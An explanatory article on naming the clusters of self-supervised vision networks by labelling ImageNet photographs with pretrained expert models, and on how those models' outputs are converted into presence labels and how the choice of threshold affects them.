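# Labelling images with pretrained expert models to name the concepts behind learned visual features

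## Learned features, clusters and the need for names

A computer-vision network can learn to group images without human labels. The groups often look sensible, but they have no names, because the network outputs numbers and nobody wrote down the criteria behind them. One way to put those criteria into words is to label the same images with models already trained to recognise objects, scenes, materials or textures, then check which labels predict which group. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) proposed this procedure in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*.

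### Feature vectors and self-supervised training

An image enters a network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its colour. A convolutional network, the older of the two common designs, passes the grid through a stack of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the previous layer's output and records how strongly each filter responds at every position. A *unit* is one filter together with its map of responses, called activations. After the last layer, the network averages each unit's map into a single number. ResNet-50, a widely used network of fifty layers, reduces an image of about 150,000 pixel values to a list of 2,048 numbers. The newer design, the vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches and relates them to one another; its "Base" size produces 768 numbers. Either list is the image's *feature vector*, or *representation*.

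No designer assigned a meaning to any single number in the vector. The useful information is largely in the distances between vectors. Any program that uses the vectors will treat two images as alike if their vectors are close together.

Training determines which images end up with similar vectors. In supervised training, people label every image and an algorithm adjusts the filters until the network's output matches the labels. Self-supervised training uses tasks made from the images themselves. Early versions cut a photograph into tiles and trained the network to reassemble them, or removed the colour and trained it to restore the colour. A more recent method makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring, and trains the network to give both copies similar vectors. On its own, this task can be solved uselessly by giving every image the same vector.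 Contrastive methods such as MoCo prevent this by pushing the vectors of different photographs apart. Clustering methods such as SeLa sort the images into groups during training and use the group numbers as labels. Self-supervised training now works at very large scale. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 6.7 billion parameters on about 1.7 billion web images and several standard research collections.

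Learning without labels still involves human influence. Lao (2026), in *Position*, points out that a photographer who centres an object has already decided what the picture is of, and that whoever assembles the collection decides which pictures to include. A web search for "cup" returns mostly cups with the handle to the right. A network trained on such pictures picks up these habits, so a group that looks like a discovery may partly reflect how people take photographs.

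### How K-means forms clusters

A *cluster* is a group of images whose feature vectors lie close together. Researchers usually find clusters with K-means, an algorithm designed to divide the vectors into K groups with the smallest total squared distance between each vector and the centre of its group. They choose K in advance.

Suppose a network gave each image only two numbers instead of 2,048, and produced these values for six photographs:

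| Photograph | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 1 | 2 |
| Sheep in a meadow | 2 | 1 |
| Horse in a field | 3 | 3 |
| Dog on a sofa | 7 | 8 |
| Cat on a bed | 8 | 6 |
| Child on a carpet | 9 | 7 |

In this example, K is 2 and the algorithm starts with the lawn dog and the horse as its two centres. It assigns every image to the nearer centre. The sheep joins the lawn dog, while the sofa dog, the cat and the child join the horse, which is far from them but still nearer than the lawn dog. The algorithm then moves each centre to the average of its group, to (1.5, 1.5) and (6.75, 6), and assigns the images again. The horse is now nearer to the first centre and changes groups. The centres move to (2, 2) and (8, 7), and the algorithm stops because no more images change groups.

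The result is two clusters with a dog in each. K-means returns only the numbers 1 and 2, so naming the clusters is a separate step. A person would probably call them "outdoors" and "indoors", but "grass" and "fabric" would fit these six pictures equally well, and so would "daylight" and "lamplight". There is no way to tell from six pictures which pair of names is right.

In 2022 Laina and colleagues used K-means to group the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet into 1,000 clusters. Because the result depends on where the cluster centres start, they ran the algorithm five times and kept the best run. Siméoni and colleagues used K-means to choose training data. They arranged about 17 billion images in five levels of clusters, from 200 million at the bottom to 25,000 at the top, and then drew images evenly across them. Captioning even the 25,000 top-level clusters by hand would be impractical.

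### What ImageNet labels leave out

A *concept*, in this field, is a property that people have a word for, such as "dog", "kitchen", "wood" or "striped". Testing whether a cluster corresponds to a concept requires a *probe dataset*, a collection of images already labelled with their concepts. ImageNet seems an obvious choice because people sorted its photographs into 1,000 classes, and most self-supervised networks train on those same photographs without the labels.

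ImageNet gives each image only one label, so a photograph of someone playing a French horn is labelled "French horn", with no label for the player. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, found a cluster that plainly consists of babies. ImageNet has no class for babies, and the most common label in the cluster was "bassinet". Anyone who named the cluster by majority vote would have concluded that the network had grouped the images by a piece of furniture.

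Other clusters in the same study split a single ImageNet class. Beach and indoor volleyball, both labelled "volleyball", fell into separate clusters. The clusters grouped dogs by fur, colour, surroundings, activity or even pose much more than by breed, which is what ImageNet's dog labels record. The clusters from the study's two networks, SeLa and MoCo, also matched each other somewhat more closely than either set matched the ImageNet classes. On a measure of agreement where identical groupings score 100, SeLa and MoCo scored 44.0 against each other, while SeLa scored 40.7 against the ImageNet classes and MoCo 37.3. Two quite different training methods thus led to partly shared grouping criteria that the labels don't capture.

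### Asking people

The direct way to name clusters is to show them to people. In earlier work on single units, raters looked at the image patches that made a unit respond most strongly, and each wrote a short phrase describing them. But two sensible people can describe the same patches differently, so in 2020 Laina and colleagues replaced free naming with a test that has a right answer.

Each participant saw ten example images from a cluster and then two new images, one from the cluster and one from outside it, and had to pick the one that belonged. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The share of correct answers measures *learnability*, or whether people can learn the grouping from examples without having to name it. A second version kept the same pairs of images but replaced the ten examples with a short written description. The share of correct answers in this version measures *describability*,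 or how well words can replace the examples.

SeLa had produced 3,000 clusters itself, and the researchers used K-means to group MoCo's vectors into another 3,000. From each network, the researchers sampled 70 clusters, ten from each of seven bands of *purity*. Purity is 1 − H / log 1000, where H is the entropy (the uncertainty) of the ImageNet labels within the cluster. A cluster scores 1 if all its images have the same label and 0.5 if they are spread evenly over about 32 labels. Each test had 20 tasks per cluster, and three people answered each task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the seven bands.

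| Network and purity | Examples, outside image random | Examples, outside image from most similar cluster | Human-written description, outside image random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 84.2 |
| SeLa, 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 94.3 |
| SeLa, 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 98.8 |
| MoCo, 0.3–0.4 | 89.8 | 56.8 | 78.3 |
| MoCo, 0.5–0.6 | 96.5 | 62.5 | 96.5 |
| MoCo, 0.9–1.0 | 99.2 | 74.8 | 98.5 |

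Clusters in the middle band mix many ImageNet labels, yet people recognised new members almost as reliably as they recognised members of real ImageNet classes (99.0%). Some groupings therefore make sense to people but have no existing label. In the lowest band, many clusters held blurry or grainy pictures. For these, a phrase like "low quality photo" sometimes helped people recognise new members better than examples did, which is why SeLa's description score is higher than its example score in that row.

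Scores were much lower, between 55% and 75%, when the outside image came from the most similar cluster. Laina and colleagues attribute this to the number of clusters. With 3,000 clusters, three times the number of ImageNet classes, K-means and SeLa probably split natural groups. That is plausible, but it also limits what the high description scores can establish, because the description test used random outside images. The word "dogs" is usually enough to tell a member of a dog cluster from a random image, but it may not explain why the network has dozens of dog clusters. The study's automatic captions had the same problem. A program captioned every image and chose the most representative caption for each cluster, and it chose "dogs playing in the grass" for 21 different SeLa clusters.

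The captions could also miss a shared material or pattern. The images in one cluster seemed to share felt as a material, and those in another a black circle, but the program described the clusters as "tennis ball" and "cup of coffee". The captioning model had learned from sentences that people attach to pictures, and these sentences rarely mention materials or patterns.

People would do better, but there are too many clusters. The study needed about 12,000 tasks and 25,829 participants to cover a little over 2% of each network's clusters. At the same rate, testing all 3,000 clusters of one network would take 240,000 tasks and 720,000 answers. The work would have to be repeated for each new network because its clusters would be new. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) had likewise concluded that human evaluation of units does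 not keep up as networks grow.

### Broden, a dense set of human labels

Labels attached to images avoid this problem, because researchers can reuse them for any number of networks. This requires a probe dataset with many more kinds of label than ImageNet has. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled one, Broden ("broadly and densely labeled"), in *Network Dissection*. They used it to name single units by comparing where a unit responds strongly with the regions that people had marked as showing a concept.

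Broden merges five existing collections, and *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) puts its size at 63,305 images. It covers six kinds of concept:

| Kind of concept | Classes | Average images per class | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
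| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Generated by program |

The stated total is 1,197 classes, but the six counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some words appear in more than one row. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while the others apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped positional distinctions such as "left", and left out any label with fewer than ten images.

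This is far more detailed than one label per image, but many classes have few examples. The average scene class has 38 images. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) kept only concepts with at least 1,000 examples, which left around 200. Images also don't all have every kind of label. A photograph from a collection that recorded only materials may well show a chair that nobody marked, so a missing label does not always mean the thing is absent. As Bau and colleagues warn, a concept outside the list cannot appear in the results.

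Broden also has too few images for naming clusters. Spread over 1,000 clusters, its images would average about 63 each, and most concepts would appear in a given cluster a handful of times or never. ImageNet would supply nearly 1,300 images per cluster, but it lacks the dense labels. Checking each of its 1.28 million photographs for each of Broden's 1,197 concepts would take about 1.5 billion yes-or-no decisions. Broden exists only because other groups had already labelled the datasets it combines. Someone would have to label a new collection, such as one of aerial photographs, from scratch.

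### Letting trained models do the labelling

In 2022 Laina and colleagues called labelling a whole dataset with all its visual concepts "cumbersome, and maybe even infeasible", and proposed using experts instead. An *expert* is a model already trained with human labels for one recognition task, which researchers reuse to label new images. A detector returns boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score. A segmenter returns a class name for every pixel. A classifier scores the whole image for each class on its list, and users normally take the class with the highest score.

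For the photograph of the child on the carpet, a detector might return a box marked "person", a segmenter might mark most of the lower half as "carpet", and a scene classifier might return "living room". None of these models was made for studying other networks. Laina and colleagues ran a collection of them over all of ImageNet and turned each output into yes-or-no labels, so every photograph had labels for objects, scenes, materials and textures as well as its one original label.

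Labelling, the step that takes the most computation, then happens only once per image collection. The same labels can be used for the clusters of any network, and fitting a simple model that predicts the clusters from the labels takes minutes on a single graphics processor. The process still depends on people, because every word an expert can return comes from labels that somebody attached to other images for another purpose. For example, the images of babies labelled "bassinet" in ImageNet can get a better name only if some expert was trained with a label for babies.

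## How expert outputs become yes-or-no labels

The experts return quite different things: boxes, maps of pixels, lists of scores, similarities between a picture and a sentence. To combine them, Laina and colleagues turned every output into *presence labels*. A presence label is a single bit, 1 if an expert reports a concept anywhere in an image and 0 if it does not. An image's presence labels, placed end to end, form its *concept vector*:

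y(x) = [y⁽¹⁾(x); y⁽²⁾(x); …; y⁽ᵐ⁾(x)]

Here x is the image, m is the number of experts, and y⁽ⁱ⁾(x) is the list of bits from expert i. The experts can be in any order, but the order must be the same for every image so that each position always stands for the same concept from the same expert.

The 2022 set had ten experts, nine of them trained models and one a colour calculation.

| Expert | Classes | Raw output | What sets a bit to 1 |
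|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images detector | 600 | Boxes, each with a class and a score | A box of that class scores above 0.5 |
| COCO segmenter | 182 | One class for every pixel | The class appears anywhere in the image |
| Places-365 scene classifier | 365 | A score for every scene | The scene has the highest score |
| SUN scene attributes | 102 | A score for every attribute | Not stated |
| MINC materials | 23 | A score for every material | The material has the highest score |
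| DTD textures | 47 | A score for every texture | The texture has the highest score |
| Colour | 11 | Pixels sorted into 11 colours | Not stated |
| Text detector | 1 | Regions that contain text | The image contains text |
| Sentiment classifier | 3 | Scores for positive, neutral and negative | The sentiment has the highest score |
| CLIP, photographic style | 9 | Similarity to each of eight sentences | The sentence matches best and scores at least 0.5; otherwise "background" |

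The class counts add up to 1,343. In most of their experiments, Laina and colleagues appended the image's original ImageNet label as another 1,000 bits, exactly one of which is 1.

### Objects and backgrounds

The object detector is a Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions of an image and then classifies each one. Its training data come from Open Images, a collection of Flickr photographs that Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) described in *The Open Images Dataset V4*. People drew or checked 14.6 million boxes on 1.74 million training photographs, covering 600 classes of object. The conversion keeps only the names of the classes that score above 0.5, so the label for "dog" is 1 whether the detector finds one dog or nine.

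The annotators' conventions affect what the bits mean. To avoid drawing two boxes around one object, Kuznetsova and colleagues removed a general label wherever a more specific one was available. A zebra has a box marked "zebra" but not "animal", and a man has one marked "man" but not "person". A detector that has learned this convention can output 0 for "person" on a photograph full of men, so the "person" bit can only be interpreted together with the bits for "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl".

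For background regions, Laina and colleagues used DeepLab-v2, a segmenter trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The original COCO labels covered *things*, countable objects with a characteristic shape, such as dogs and bicycles. In *COCO-Stuff*, Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari (2016) added labels for *stuff*, shapeless regions such as grass, sky and walls, to all 164,000 images. They fixed the list of 91 stuff classes in advance and made them mutually exclusive, because annotators who choose their own words may label a grassy field "grass" in one picture and "field" in another.

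Laina and colleagues tried requiring a minimum confidence or a minimum area before counting a class as present, but keeping every predicted class worked best. A class's bit is therefore set to 1 even if the expert predicts it for only a single pixel.

The paper's text describes the Open Images model as a detector and the COCO model as a segmenter, but its summary table swaps the two tasks. The text must be right, since the Open Images model is Faster R-CNN, which does detection, and the COCO model is DeepLab, which does segmentation.

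The table's figure of 91 thing classes is also 11 too high. Caesar and colleagues explain in their notes on the dataset that COCO's numbering reserves 91 places for things, but 11 of these classes have no outlines: blender, desk, door, eye glasses, hair brush, hat, mirror, plate, shoe, street sign and window. A segmenter trained without examples of hats will not return "hat", so these 11 bits are almost certainly 0 for every image. Desks, doors, mirrors and windows can still appear through stuff classes with similar names, but a 0 for "hat" or "shoe" doesn't show whether the image contains one.

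### Scenes, materials and textures

The scene expert is a ResNet-50 trained on Places-365, which has about 1.8 million photographs in 365 categories. Its vocabulary goes back to SUN, an older database. According to *Places* (2016), the SUN team collected 70,000 terms that could complete a phrase such as "I am in a place", then merged synonyms to reach about 900 categories. The 2022 conversion rule keeps only the top-scoring scene, so it can discard a close second. For one photograph, a Places-365 model gave "patio" 0.519 and "restaurant patio" 0.394, and the rule would discard "restaurant patio".

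A single scene name gives little information about what a place is like, so Laina and colleagues added a model that predicts scene attributes. Its training labels come from *The SUN Attribute Database* (Patterson, Xu and colleagues, 2014), which covers 14,340 images. The database's 102 attributes are made up of 38 materials, 11 surface properties, 36 functions and 17 properties of spatial layout, such as "enclosed". Three workers judged every attribute for every image, and an attribute counted as present if at least two said yes.

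For materials, surfaces and layout, Patterson and colleagues told the workers to say yes only if the property was present. For functions, such as "playing" or "cooking", the workers were to say yes if the activity was *likely* to happen there, so an empty kitchen counts as "cooking". A 1 for a function attribute therefore describes the kind of place, whether or not anyone in the picture is doing the activity.

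The attribute model returns a score for each of the 102 attributes, and several can apply at once. Turning these scores into yes-or-no labels requires a cut-off, which Laina and colleagues do not give. The study's code page, *Quantized Reverse Probing*, listed the code, models and data as "coming soon", so it did not provide the cut-off either.

The material expert was trained on the Materials in Context Database (MINC), which Bell, Upchurch and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Material Recognition in the Wild with the Materials in Context Database*. It contains about three million square patches cut from photographs on Flickr and the interior-design site Houzz, each labelled with the material at its centre. The 23 categories range in size from wood (564,891 patches) to wallpaper (14,954), and include an "other" category that combines several small ones. The label "stone" also covers concrete,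 and "polished stone" covers both granite and marble, because many workers could not tell the materials in each pair apart.

Bell and colleagues moved their own patch classifier across an image to find the material at every pixel. The 2022 expert returns only one material per photograph. That is enough for a close-up of a brick wall, but in a kitchen with wooden cupboards, a tiled wall and a steel sink, it leaves out two of the three materials.

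The texture expert has the same design and rule, but its training images come from the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD). To build this dataset, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (*Describing Textures in the Wild*, 2013) started with 98 texture words from a psychological study, dropped those that did not describe visual patterns and merged near-synonyms. That left 47 words, among them "banded", "cobwebbed", "knitted" and "zigzagged", with 120 images for each. Workers kept only pictures that a texture almost entirely filled, so the expert learned from close-ups and then had to label whole scenes. Cimpoi and colleagues also stress that several texture words can apply at once, as with marble that is veined, stratified and cracked. Their dataset records such combinations, but the 2022 expert returns only one word.

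Laina and colleagues sorted the experts into groups called objects, scenes, materials, textures and other, but these names don't always match what the groups contain. Of the 114 bits in the material group, 91 are stuff classes, which include regions such as sky, snow and trees as well as true materials. Another 38 bits, from the SUN attributes, describe materials but belong to the scene group. If the material group helps to predict a cluster, the useful label may therefore well be a region such as sky.

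### Colour, text, sentiment and photographic style

For colour, the study used the 11 colours of the Broden dataset. It describes the method only as "quantization", which in this context normally means replacing each pixel's exact colour with the nearest one on a short list. This doesn't specify how pixel colours become yes-or-no labels for a whole image. The rule might keep only the most common colour, every colour that covers some minimum area, or every colour that occurs. A colourful photograph could have one colour bit set to 1 under the first rule and all 11 under the last.

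The text expert is CRAFT, a model that finds regions of writing. Laina and colleagues wanted to know whether camera dates and watermarks affect how networks group images, so they needed only a yes-or-no label for whether an image contains text. A street sign and a full page of print both get a 1, regardless of the words.

Another classifier, trained on pictures from Twitter, labels each image's sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. Laina and colleagues found its predictions "somewhat unreliable" and suspected this was partly because sentiment is subjective. Neither text nor sentiment labels made much difference to their results.

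Photographic style had no ready-made classifier, so the study used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. CLIP turns an image into one vector and a sentence into another. The dot product of the two vectors, each scaled to length one, measures how well the image and sentence match. Laina and colleagues wrote eight descriptions. Some named a type of image, such as "macro photography", "a painting" and "a portrait", and others described grain, blur, a soft background or a vector illustration. The best match becomes the image's style if its score is at least 0.5. Otherwise the image goes into a ninth class called "background", which means "none of these".

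CLIP is the only expert in the set for which the researchers could write their own list of concepts. They say this makes it useful wherever no labelled dataset exists.

### What a zero means

All these bits look alike in the concept vector, but a 0 can mean quite different things.

The object detector, the attribute model and the text detector each give an independent answer for each concept, so any number of their bits can be 1, including none. A 0 for "dog" from the object detector means that no dog box scored highly enough, whether or not the picture also contains a cat. There may be no dog, or the detector may have missed it.

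The scene, material, texture and sentiment classifiers make a *forced choice*. Classifiers of this kind normally convert their raw scores s₁, s₂, … into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

For each photograph, the scene class with the largest share gets a 1 and the other 364 get a 0. A 0 for "kitchen" means only that another scene scored higher. The picture may still show part of a kitchen, and "kitchen" may have scored just below "dining room".

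Giving a 1 to the highest-scoring class can mislabel an image, such as one of a plain white wall. The material classifier can label the wall "painted", which is one of MINC's categories, and it has "other" for more unusual surfaces. But none of the texture classifier's 47 words means "smooth" or "plain", and it has no class for "no texture". Its shares still add up to 1, so the largest must be at least 1/47, or about 0.02. If the highest is "stained" at 0.05, the wall gets a 1 for "stained", just as a badly stained tablecloth would at 0.95.

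With CLIP, an image gets a 1 only for the description that matches it best, and only if that description scores at least 0.5. An image can therefore get a 0 for a description that fits it. A sharp portrait with a soft background fits at least three of the descriptions but can get a 1 for only one. The labels also depend on which descriptions are on the list. If the researchers added "a black and white photo", some images would lose their 1 for "portrait" even though neither the images nor CLIP had changed.

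The COCO segmenter mixes two of these types. Each pixel gets exactly one class, as in a forced choice, but different pixels can get different classes, so many bits can be 1 for the same image. A 0 means that the class did not score highest at any pixel. A small, distant boat may get a 0 for "boat" because "sea" scores higher at every one of its pixels, even if "boat" comes second at all of them.

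Every image, even one of a blank wall, has at least five bits set to 1, one each for scene, material, texture, sentiment and style, counting "background" as a style. Unlike a 1 from a detector, which is evidence that something is there, a 1 from a texture classifier may only mean that the other 46 words fitted even worse.

### A French horn in the park

Suppose a photograph shows a man playing a French horn in a park, with trees behind him and an empty folding chair at the edge of the lawn. The table below uses invented outputs and an assumed cut-off of 0.5 for the scene attributes.

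| Expert | Raw output | Bits set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Images | Man 0.97, tree 0.90, human face 0.88, French horn 0.81, second tree 0.64, chair 0.34 | Man, tree, human face, French horn |
| COCO | Grass 46% of pixels, tree 28%, person 15%, sky 9%, metal 2% | Grass, tree, person, sky, metal |
| Places-365 | Park 0.41, lawn 0.33, picnic area 0.09 | Park |
| SUN attributes | Natural light 0.95, vegetation 0.93, open area 0.81, playing 0.57 | All four |
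| MINC | Foliage 0.52, metal 0.17, fabric 0.12 | Foliage |
| DTD | Matted 0.11, fibrous 0.09 | Matted |
| Colour | Mostly green, some blue, black and yellow | Green, and perhaps others |
| Text | No text regions | None |
| Sentiment | Neutral 0.44, positive 0.42, negative 0.14 | Neutral |
| CLIP | Soft background 0.27, portrait 0.26 | Background |

If colour contributes only "green", the concept vector has 19 ones and 1,324 zeros. The ImageNet label "French horn" would add one more 1.

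Converting the experts' outputs to yes-or-no labels discards information from each of them. From the detector, it drops the positions and sizes of the boxes, the second tree, and the chair, which scored too low. The segmenter's bits no longer show that grass covers 23 times as much of the picture as metal. COCO has no class for musical instruments, so in this example the segmenter assigned the horn's pixels to "metal", and the horn can't be identified from that bit alone. The conversion also drops "lawn", although it scored nearly as high as "park". The texture label has the same weight as the others, despite a share of only 0.11. The "neutral" label doesn't show that it beat "positive" by only 0.02. CLIP's best match was the soft background, but its score of 0.27, a typical size for CLIP's dot products, is too low for the rule, so the photograph has no style except "background".

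Some concepts appear twice in the vector. The detector and the segmenter both find a tree, and each sets its own tree bit. The detector uses only the most specific word for an object, so it sets "man" for the man, and the segmenter adds the more general "person".

No bit records that the man is *playing* the horn. The SUN attribute "playing" is a function attribute, so a 1 means only that playing is likely in a place of this kind. An empty playground could also get a 1. The same 19 bits would fit a photograph of a man walking past a horn left on the grass.

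Open Images contains labels for relations, such as "woman playing guitar", but they are separate from the boxes that a detector learns from. Kuznetsova and colleagues' results suggest that it is unsafe to infer a relation from two objects appearing in the same picture. For each relation on their list, annotators looked at pairs of objects of the right classes whose boxes overlapped after being slightly enlarged, and confirmed the relation in only 28.2% of cases. The figure would be higher for the most obvious relations, such as a man wearing a shirt, which the list left out. However, the annotated pairs were close together, which presence labels do not establish.

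Laina and colleagues found two clusters in the vectors of the network MoCo-v2 that both fitted the ImageNet label "French horn". Labels such as "person" explained the difference between them, and the study gives "person playing the french horn" as an example of a combined concept. The yes-or-no labels support only "person and French horn". Whoever reads the labels adds "playing", which is a reasonable guess because people photographed with French horns are usually playing them.

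### One set of labels for every network

The same labels can be used for any network, because the concept vector depends on x but not on the network under study. Laina and colleagues used one set of labels to compare around thirty networks, so differences in the networks' scores cannot come from differences in the labels.

Running nine models once over the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs takes about 11.5 million image-by-model computations, whereas repeating this for thirty networks would have taken about 346 million. The study does not report how long the single pass took. At one bit per label, 1,343 labels for every photograph would fit into about 215 megabytes in total.

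The remaining work for each new network is fairly quick. Its feature vectors have to be computed and stored once. K-means then took less than five minutes for 256,000 vectors of 2,048 numbers on four RTX A4000 graphics cards. The full ImageNet set is about five times larger and might take up to about 25 minutes. For the linear model that predicts clusters from labels, one pass through the data took two seconds on a single card, and training stopped after at most 100 passes, or a little over three minutes. Training 150 of these linear models, one for each of five clusterings of thirty networks, would take about eight hours.

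The more common test, which predicts ImageNet labels from a network's features, is much slower because it typically makes new random crops of the photographs throughout training, and the network has to process every crop. The concept labels and cluster numbers stay fixed, so a linear model can be trained on them without processing any images.

Adding an expert requires running only that model over the collection and appending its bits to each vector. A new image collection requires running all the experts again. When Laina and colleagues repeated their experiment on Places-365, they had to label those images too, but they could replace the ImageNet labels with the scene labels that people had already given each photograph.

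## What a threshold does to a concept label

A *threshold* is the score above which an expert's output becomes a "yes". In the French horn example, the detector gave the folding chair 0.34, so a threshold of 0.5 sets the chair's bit to 0 and a threshold of 0.3 sets it to 1. Moving the threshold can change thousands of labels for one concept across a collection, and this may change which concepts seem to explain a cluster.

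### Precision, recall and rare concepts

*Recall* is the share of images containing a concept that get a "yes". *Precision* is the share of "yes" labels that are correct. The *false-positive rate* is the share of images without the concept that get a "yes". Lowering the cut-off never reduces recall, because every image that already had a "yes" keeps it. But it usually reduces precision, because the additional "yes" labels are less certain.

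Suppose a concept appears in 1% of ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, and an expert produces these invented results at two cut-offs:

| | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Correct "yes" labels | 10,240 | 6,400 |
| Wrong "yes" labels | 12,672 | 1,267 |
| Precision | 45% | 83% |

At the lower cut-off, more than half of the "yes" labels are wrong, even though 99% of the images without the concept correctly get a "no". There are 99 times as many images without the concept as with it, so a small error rate produces many wrong labels. If b is the share of images that contain the concept, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

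precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

At 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, precision is 95% for a concept that appears in a fifth of images, but only 7% for a concept that appears in one image in a thousand.

A label with low precision can still have a clear link with a cluster. With 1,000 clusters, each holds about 1,280 photographs. If one cluster consists of all the flute photographs in the collection, and the false "flute" labels are spread evenly across the other clusters, then 80% of the flute cluster gets the label, compared with about 1% of each of the others. The link is obvious, even though 93% of all "flute" labels are wrong.

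False labels do more damage when most of them fall in one cluster. If the detector gives oboes a "flute" score of about 0.55, a cut-off of 0.5 labels an entire cluster of oboes "flute", while a cut-off of 0.6 labels none of it. A high cut-off can also hide a real link between a cluster and a concept. A cluster of distant kites that all score about 0.35 gets no "kite" labels at a cut-off of 0.5, but would get them at 0.3.

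### One cut-off for every class

Laina and colleagues (2022) used a cut-off of 0.5 for all 600 classes of their object detector, although there was already evidence that the best cut-off varies widely between classes. In *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) searched for the cut-off that gave each of COCO's 80 object classes the lowest combined error from false detections, missed objects and badly fitting boxes. The best cut-offs ranged from 0.18 to 0.93 for one version of Faster R-CNN, the type of detector Laina and colleagues used, and from 0.26 to 0.60 for a version of RetinaNet, another detector.

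They also compared a shared cut-off of 0.5 with a separate cut-off for each class, on 346 videos showing 15 classes of object. For buses, a cut-off of 0.27 reduced the share missed from 57.1% to 46.1% but raised the share of bus detections that were false from 13.7% to 19.3%. For cows, a cut-off of 0.61 gave slightly more misses and fewer false detections. Averaged over all 15 classes, the combined error fell only from 0.656 to 0.651, because most of the best cut-offs were close to 0.5.

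A shared cut-off can seem harmless on average but still be wrong for particular words, which matters when a cluster's name depends on one or two of them. The exact values would differ for presence labels, which need only one detection per image and don't depend on how well the box fits.

An object's size also affects its confidence score. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, studied detectors that look for any phrase a user types. With one of them, GroundingDINO, small objects in COCO photographs scored 0.180 on average and large ones 0.520. The cut-off had to be 0.476 to find half of the large objects and 0.129 to find half of the small ones. The wording of the phrase also changed the scores. When "an object" replaced a specific phrase such as "a dog", the average score for the same boxes fell from 0.403 to 0.194.

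A separate cut-off for each size seems the obvious remedy, but it didn't help with small objects. Soon and Hsieh measured the effect with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best possible cut-off for small objects raised F1 by only 0.001, because correct and false detections had similar scores. The gain for large objects was 0.102.

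A cut-off of 0.5 would be far too high for most detectors of this kind. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tuned the cut-offs of four such detectors on a standard collection, and the best values were 0.15 or 0.2. Even a tuned value may not suit a new phrase. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) tested detectors on images of plants and found that the same object may score 0.78 with one phrase and 0.15 with another.

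### When a score is a probability

A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match its precision, so that about 70% of the detections scoring 0.7 are correct. If the scores are calibrated probabilities that an image contains the concept, a cut-off of 0.5 produces the fewest wrong labels overall, because it accepts exactly the labels that are more likely right than wrong.

Minimising errors may not be the best goal for a rare concept. If a concept appears in 1% of images, answering "no" for every image would be 99% accurate. Researchers often maximise F1 instead. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that with calibrated scores, the best cut-off for F1 is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach. If the highest possible F1 for "flute" is 0.6, the cut-off should be 0.3. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the best cut-off is never above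 0.5.

Maximising F1 can give absurd results when an expert model's scores carry no information about which images contain a concept. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of images and the expert gives every image a score of 0.01. These scores are calibrated, but they don't distinguish any image from another. Lipton and colleagues showed that the best choice for F1 is then to label every image "yes". Precision is 1%, recall is 100% and F1 is about 0.0198. The optimal threshold is half of that F1, 0.0099, which is just below every image's score. A researcher who tuned all 600 detector classes this way could end up applying labels very often for the concepts the detector recognises worst.

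Real detectors are often poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) measured this by sorting detections into bands by score and finding the gap between average score and precision in each band. It then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more detections. The D-DETR detector had an average gap of 12.8 percentage points on COCO photographs. The researchers then fitted a curve to convert each raw score into a corrected one. A curve fitted on other COCO photographs reduced the gap to 1.3 points, but one fitted on Objects365, a different collection, increased it to 14.2.

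Correcting the scores of an expert trained on Open Images for use on ImageNet requires ImageNet photographs with the right concept labels, which are what the expert is meant to supply. A labelled sample would be enough, though. If people checked 100 photographs in each of ten score bands for each of the 600 classes, they would make 600,000 yes-or-no decisions, compared with 1.5 billion to check every photograph for all of Broden's concepts.

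Calibrating the detections would still not show how many objects the detector missed. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a missed object has no score to calibrate. Estimating recall would require people to look at photographs without detections as well.

### Choosing a cut-off by its results

Laina and colleagues kept every class that the COCO segmenter predicted because this "performed best". They don't define "best", but they measure performance in the study by how well the labels predict the clusters. If they used the same measure here, they chose the rule whose labels best predicted the clusters that those labels were supposed to explain.

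If the labels' errors are random, they make clusters harder to predict, so the threshold rule that predicts clusters best is probably the most accurate and a reasonable choice. Requiring a minimum area can also remove useful information. For example, a narrow strip of sea at the edge of a photograph may be the only sign that it shows a beach.

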